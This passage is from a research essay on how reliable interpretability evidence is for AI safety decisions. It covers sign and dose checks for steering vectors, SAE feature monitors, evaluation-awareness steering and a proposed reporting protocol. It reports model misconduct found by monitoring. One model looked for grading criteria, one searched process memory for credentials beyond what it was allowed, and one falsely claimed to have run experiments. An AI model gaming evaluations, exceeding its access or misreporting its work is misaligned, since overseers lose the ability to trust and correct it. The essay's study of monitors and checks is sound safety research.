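
### Which way the evidence leans

Selective publication could bias the evidence in either direction, but published checks probably overstate how often claims fail, because a failed check of a famous method makes a more interesting paper than a passed one. Confirmations may also appear in less visible places, such as forum posts. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a forum post, reports a replication of an experiment that tested whether a model can control its internal representation of a word when told to think, or not to think, about it.

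Researchers also hide failures by choosing cases that are likely to work. Zai and colleagues cite a report that adding steering vectors succeeds when the vectors are roughly perpendicular, and Feng and colleagues chose their pair for this reason. Someone whose vectors don't combine may drop the experiment, or change the layer and dose until they do. Often, failures go undetected because nobody runs the check. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) points out that steering studies usually test one concept at a time, which leaves joint effects unmeasured.

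The way researchers measure an effect can also create a finding. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) traces an apparent trend in steering across model sizes to a combination of three choices: using raw units, reading the effect from the first token, and always steering two thirds of the way through the model. With a different readout and 24 concepts, none of the four combinations of units and steering depth gave a significant trend. Researchers who had used only the original method would have reported the trend as a result.

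Nearly all the checks used open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, because outsiders can't read or change the activations of the most capable commercial models. It isn't clear how this choice of models affects the failure rate. Task vectors combined best in the largest model that Todd and colleagues tested, and truth probes handled negation better in larger Llama models. But Janiak and colleagues found sharper plateaus in larger models, which would make scaling checks harder to pass.

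The evidence is also less varied than the number of papers suggests, because many studies use the same few models and the same task of completing a sentence with a name. Some pairs of papers seem to report the same experiment. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), like Bas and Novak, covers 50 behaviours and finds no relationship between how well separated the training examples are and how well steering works. Counting these as two results would overstate the sample size.

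### A design that would give a rate

Estimating the failure rate requires a random sample of papers. Transparent Replications repeats recent psychology studies chosen at random from leading journals, so that its results reflect the current state of the field. A similar project for interpretability could list all the papers from the past two years that make a linear or causal claim about an open-weight model, and draw 100 at random. Drawing separately from papers on steering, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits would ensure that the sample includes enough of each to study.

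For each paper, two people would identify the main claim without knowing how any check had turned out. They would write down the equation it implies, the readout, the doses and the tolerance, then ask the original authors to correct any misreading. Some claims won't imply an equation, and the census should report how many rather than force a test on them. Identifying claims this way also prevents a check from refuting something nobody claimed. For example, *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when taken from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. That refutes the claim that the vector is the same in every format, but not the claim that it triggers the task in the format it came from.

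The team would then fix the scoring rules before taking any measurements, as Pinto did for one test by registering the models and the scoring rule in advance. They should reproduce the original effect before running the check, because an effect that can't be reproduced is a different kind of failure from one that can be reproduced but isn't additive. Each check also needs a case that ought to pass and one that ought to fail. The team would record "pass", "fail" or "undecided" under each of the three marks: exact, within tolerance and right sign.

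An estimate based on one claim from each of 100 papers would be accurate to about 10 percentage points either way if the true failure rate were near 50%. Taking more claims from each paper narrows this margin less than the number of claims suggests, because claims in the same paper tend to pass or fail together. Joshi and colleagues' interval was about 9.5 points either way for 185 claims from 50 papers, whereas 185 independent claims would have given about 7.

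Papers that nobody can rerun would add more uncertainty than sampling error. Suppose 40 of the 100 papers lack usable code or models, and 20 of the other 60 fail. The failure rate is 33% among the papers tested, but it could be from 20% to 60% for the full sample. Reimplementing the missing experiments would narrow that range, though it takes much longer than running existing code. Human evaluators in Bai and colleagues' study needed about 2.2 hours per project on average, and often more than three for human-written code, even with a checklist and the files available. AI agents could do much of this work, but Haklay and colleagues found signs that their agent had memorised at least one published analysis. A census that used agents would therefore have to score the new measurements, not the agent's account of what the paper found.

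## Should the checks be required before safety decisions?

An unreliable steering vector does little harm in a workshop paper, but it matters more when a company uses steering vectors to judge whether a model is safe to release, as at least one company now does.

### Steering in release assessments

Developers of large models publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model, and sometimes risk reports, which argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. Both have to deal with evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge for its alignment assessments. One of its responses was to steer the model against its internal representations of being tested. It ran most of the evaluations on which its argument depends both with and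 without this steering.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was adequately managed, but it based this on all its evidence, including data from real use, and gave its more open-ended interpretability work limited weight. It thought that several person-weeks of investigation would probably have revealed misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but not ones that appear only in situations nobody studied.

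The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a steering experiment of this kind. Anthropic built three vectors from paired prompts, one each for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. It subtracted each vector at every layer with a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average length of an activation in the middle layer. This was roughly the highest strength that kept garbled output negligible. As controls, it used vectors from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

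Subtracting the evaluation vectors made an early version of the model less often mention being tested and behave moderately worse in simulated conversations, mainly by cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it. It still behaved better than two older Claude models did without steering. The control vectors had smaller or non-significant effects. The controls are sensible, but the experiment used only one sign and one strength of steering.

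### SAE features as monitors

Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. It trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). It then sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a feature's peak strength was in the top 1% for a reference set. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its file system for the grading criteria.

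Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that it had found using the features, so the features affected real decisions. Validation was mostly human review, which can catch false alarms but not transcripts where a feature should have been active and wasn't.

One steering experiment serves as a check on sign and dose. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit. The model lacked the credentials and searched for them in the memory of a running process, while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. When Anthropic subtracted the feature, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Adding the feature at moderate doses also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. If the effect had reversed with the sign, adding the feature would have increased the search. In some other settings, moderate doses increased the bad behaviour and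 higher doses reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky act and disapproval of it, and that the disapproval has the stronger effect at high doses.

Anyone who had tested a single dose would have misunderstood this feature. For vectors that represent emotions and personality traits, Anthropic also plots the rate of destructive actions under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This difference, $f(v) - f(-v)$, could hide a similar case because, like the steerability slope, it leaves out the sum $f(v) + f(-v)$. If positive and negative steering each lowered the rate by 40 percentage points, the difference would be zero and the vector would appear to do nothing.

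### Descriptions in place of directions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, relies on a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). In an NLA, one network translates an activation into a few phrases of English, and a second network turns those phrases back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation matches the original.

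Anthropic used the NLA to judge whether it could trust its alignment assessment. A Claude-based investigator used the tool to look for places where the NLA's descriptions differed from what the model had written or done. In one transcript, the model claimed a new strategy for a browser game had won decisively in its runs, although it had run nothing. The NLA's description of the activations there included "never actually ran it in the session". People reviewed the patterns the investigator found, and Anthropic judged that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. Anthropic reports no steering experiment to confirm the descriptions in this analysis, and most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model.

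Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction is weak evidence for a description. A phrase can contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They also recount an experiment that comes closer to a proper test. Researchers changed a description of the model's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model ended its line with "mouse" about half the time. The sign and dose checks apply to such a vector. Subtracting it should turn a planned "mouse" into "rabbit", and adding half of it should have a smaller effect.

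All these cases come from one company, so they are no guide to how other developers use or validate such evidence.

### What a requirement would catch

A wrong sign is easy to find, and missing one could mislead a developer about a model's safety. Some vectors detect a concept but suppress it when added, as with the inverted heads. Suppose a developer subtracted such a vector to make a model less aware of being tested. The model would become more aware and might behave better as a result, and the developer would conclude that its tests were trustworthy. Anthropic partly guarded against this error by also measuring how often the model mentioned being tested, and that rate fell. A vector's label is no substitute for such a measurement. In the Mythos Preview experiments, adding vectors for peaceful and relaxed moods made destructive actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated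 less before acting.

Errors about dose are subtler. A developer wants to know how the model would behave if it had no suspicion of a test, but a strength of 0.1 may remove only part of the suspicion, so the developer has to extrapolate. One more run, at 0.05, would distinguish two cases. If misbehaviour rises half as much at 0.05 as at 0.1, a straight line is a reasonable first guess. If it rises only a tenth as much, behaviour is getting worse quickly at the point where the measurements stop.

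Dose would matter even more if developers steered models in public use. thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic announced it would covertly limit how much Claude Fable 5 helped people develop frontier models, using methods that included steering vectors. Users would have had no way to notice a badly chosen dose under this plan. After heavy criticism, Anthropic withdrew it within 48 hours and switched to a visible fallback to an older model.

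A requirement could also make developers set their thresholds in advance. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, argues that a claim that misses such a threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, adds that a success isn't evidence if the researcher kept replacing failed methods until one worked. For example, if ten vectors have no real effect and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to. A developer with a release date has more reason than most researchers to stop at the first apparent success.

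### What the checks cost

A developer that has tested a vector already has results with no steering and at the working dose. For each direction, the sign check needs one more run, at the opposite dose, and the scaling check needs another, at double or half the dose. The number of runs grows faster for pairs, because $n$ directions form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and each needs its own run.

| Directions | Extra runs for sign and dose | Extra runs for all pairs |
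|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 20 | 40 | 190 |
| 100 | 200 | 4,950 |

Each run repeats the whole evaluation with a different vector, so the compute it needs depends on the readout. Measuring a logit on a few hundred saved prompts takes little compute, but Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1 used about 4,100 investigations, most of which contained many conversations. Repeating that audit 40 times would take about 164,000 investigations, and 190 times would take about 779,000.

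A simpler readout can greatly reduce the compute these checks need. To study destructive actions in Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before the action and sampled new continuations, which avoids generating each conversation from the start. A developer could run the checks on continuations like these and run the full audit only on the most important vectors.

If the developer tested 190 pairs and flagged every deviation outside its 95% range, nine or ten pairs would also fail by chance on average, even if every pair added exactly. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the developer would have to set the limit at 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping the limit at the same number of logits would then take about three and a half times as many prompts.

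But few decisions depend on all 190 pairs. A developer that steers with one vector at a time, or only reads features, doesn't need to check any of them. A developer that applies all 20 vectors together can compare their combined effect with the sum of their 20 separate effects, which takes one extra run. To second order, the difference is the sum of all 190 interaction terms. Large interactions could cancel in that sum, so a small difference would support additivity for the combination in use but not for others.

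### Objections and replies

A strict requirement could make developers discard good evidence. When a steering check fails, the only false assumption may be that the later layers respond linearly. The feature for unsafe code fails the sign check badly, but it may still be an excellent detector of unsafe code, because detection doesn't depend on the effect of adding the feature.

The check has to match the use. If a decision relies on steering, a non-linear response is a problem whatever its cause. If it relies on a monitor, the relevant check is to change the text and see whether the feature stays active. For instance, a feature for deception should stay active when the deception occurs in the middle of a long coding task. This isn't guaranteed, since nouns lost many of their features when Bolik and colleagues added adjectives.

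Another objection is that passing the checks will create false confidence, which Barez and colleagues include among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Many different vectors can pass the same checks, and even a careful control may not reveal the problem. Eftekharizadeh studied models that answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This hint made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the hint, so Eftekharizadeh tested whether the computation behind the explanations used it.

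In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that recovered the hint with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. For all three random seeds, intervening along it had a larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction built by the same procedure from scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so only the remaining 24–39% could be specific to what the hint said.

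Scrambled-label controls therefore partly address the worry about false confidence, but they cannot establish what a direction means. Šekrst and Geld point out that when researchers steered a model towards and against evaluation awareness, the NLA's measure of awareness moved the expected way each time. This result passes the sign check, but a state that represents artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would have responded in the same way. Testing on real users' messages that happen to look artificial would help separate these explanations. Until someone runs such a test, a developer who reports a pass should claim only that the effect has the expected sign.

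A claim that passes the checks can also fail them after further training. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, and it ran many of its experiments on early versions of Mythos Preview. A developer would have to repeat at least the sign check on the version it releases.

Some tools are also useful without being linear. A monitor can help people find bad transcripts even if its output isn't proportional to anything, and a vector that works at one dose may be all a developer needs. This is a good reason not to require developers to pass the checks, but a weak reason not to require them to report the results, because others who plan to use a vector need to know if it works only near one dose.

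The last objection is that other tests would be a better use of effort. In an interchange intervention, a researcher replaces part of a model's internal state with the state for a different input and predicts the new answer. In an example from Šekrst and Geld, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This tests what the features mean, whereas a direction that only made the word "Austin" more likely could pass every scaling and negation check. But such experiments take much more human effort per prompt. They also test only one strength, so they don't show what half the change would do.

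Predicting effects on new cases is the other main alternative, and it overlaps with the algebraic checks more than one might expect. McCann tested a popular shortcut called attribution patching, which predicts the effect of replacing a component's output from the gradient alone. If the replacement changes the output by $\delta$, the prediction is $g^\top\delta$. Now suppose the effect scales exactly, so that $f(t\delta) = t f(\delta)$ for every dose $t$ between 0 and 1. Then

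$$f(\delta) = \lim_{t\to 0}\frac{f(t\delta)}{t} = g^\top\delta ,$$

and the shortcut is exact. In five small trained networks, however, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and in a 70-million-parameter language model it was 0.05. The effects therefore cannot have scaled over the whole range. A developer could have discovered this by measuring a half replacement, or if necessary a few smaller ones, without any theory of what the components do.

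### Four proposed standards

Several papers from 2026 propose standards for interpretability evidence. None of the four below lists additivity, scaling or negation among its main requirements.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. Their examples include testing a method on random models or scrambled labels, varying the prompts, and following up a probe with an intervention. They also propose tracking which claims depend on others. This would make the consistency checks more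 valuable, because a reversed sign in one vector would cast doubt on every claim built on it.

They are wary of strict requirements, warning that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour and that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice. This is a fair argument against making the consistency checks a legal condition for release now. It is also a reason for developers to start reporting the results of these checks, since people can't refine them without running them.

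Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could be used to evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They complain that intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, or has different effects on similar inputs. Before a claim is used to fix a model, they would require a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it, and clear criteria for success and failure. These are the right demands, but they don't define "predictable". The sign and dose checks are one way to make it precise.

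McCann's standard is the most numerical. It applies to a complete description of a network, and sets four thresholds before the analysis.

| What the description must match | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The network's behaviour | KL divergence | Below 0.0001 |
| Its weights | Largest mean squared error | Below 0.001 |
| The effects of patching single components | Correlation, predicted and measured | Above 0.99 |
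| The effects of removing single components | Correlation, predicted and measured | Above 0.99 |

McCann applied these tests to a network with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets. The behavioural test failed by a factor of 1.74. The other three passed, but McCann admits that they could hardly have failed, because the description was built from the trained network's own weights and the method that replaced attribution patching equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. The tests became meaningful only when McCann used one trained network to predict the effects in others, where the correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69. Setting a numerical threshold therefore does not ensure that a check can fail.

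An algebraic check would also catch errors that the last two thresholds miss. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions that were all ten times too small would still have a correlation of 1. Both tests also change only one component at a time, so they would miss an interaction between two heads that back each other up.

Eftekharizadeh's standard is the closest in spirit to the consistency checks. It compares the effect of the intended intervention, $I_C$, with that of a control, $I_0$, which is built in the same way but carries no information about the variable:

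$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0).$$

A positive claim requires this difference to be reliably in the expected direction. The researcher chooses the layer before seeing any effects and analyses the test data once. A failure means only that the claim is not established, because the model might use the variable in some other way.

The standard also requires researchers to measure how much each intervention changed the activations, since two directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. One result, in a fourth model, did pass its control, but the intended edits and the control edits were unequal in size. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the doubt about it, and didn't adjust the criterion. Checking how the effect changes with dose would show how much of the difference in effect the unequal sizes could explain.

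### A reporting protocol

The protocol proposed below would require developers to run the checks and publish the results whenever a claim about a direction supports a safety decision, but the claim would not have to pass.

1. State the claim and the decision that depends on it. Name the version of the model, the layer, the token positions, the readout and the range of doses.
2. Fix the tolerance and the number of prompts before measuring anything. The tolerance should come from the decision: how far off would the predicted effect have to be before the decision changed?
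3. Run the vector at its working dose and at the opposite dose. Report both effects and not just the difference between them.
4. Run it at half the working dose, or at double if the text stays coherent there.
5. Run every pair of vectors that the developer uses together, at doses where the combination still gives coherent text.
6. Repeat these runs with random directions of the same length, and with a vector built by the same procedure from scrambled labels. Measure the size of the edits that each one really makes.
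7. If the claim is about a monitor, replace steps 3 to 5 with texts in which the concept is stronger or weaker, negated, or combined with others. Use scrambled labels as the control here too.
8. Report every check as passed, failed or undecided, including those for vectors that the developer abandoned. After a failure, say whether the decision would stand without that evidence.
9. Repeat at least the sign check on the version that the developer releases.

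For example, Anthropic already had results for each of its three evaluation-awareness vectors at a strength of −0.1. The protocol would add nine runs, with three at −0.05, three at +0.1 and three for pairs of vectors. Each vector in a pair could have a strength of −0.05, since the single-vector runs at −0.05 would measure its separate effect. This would also keep the combined strength below the maximum if the vectors are roughly perpendicular. Three control vectors, already tested at −0.1, would need another nine runs.

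If each run used about 720 investigations, as many as in a smaller audit Anthropic ran for Mythos 5.1, the 18 runs would take about 12,960 investigations, a little more than three full audits. The error bars would be about 2.4 times as wide as in a full audit, so some results might be inconclusive. Misbehaviour is already rare and can rise much more than it can fall, so the sign check should test only whether the two doses have opposite effects.
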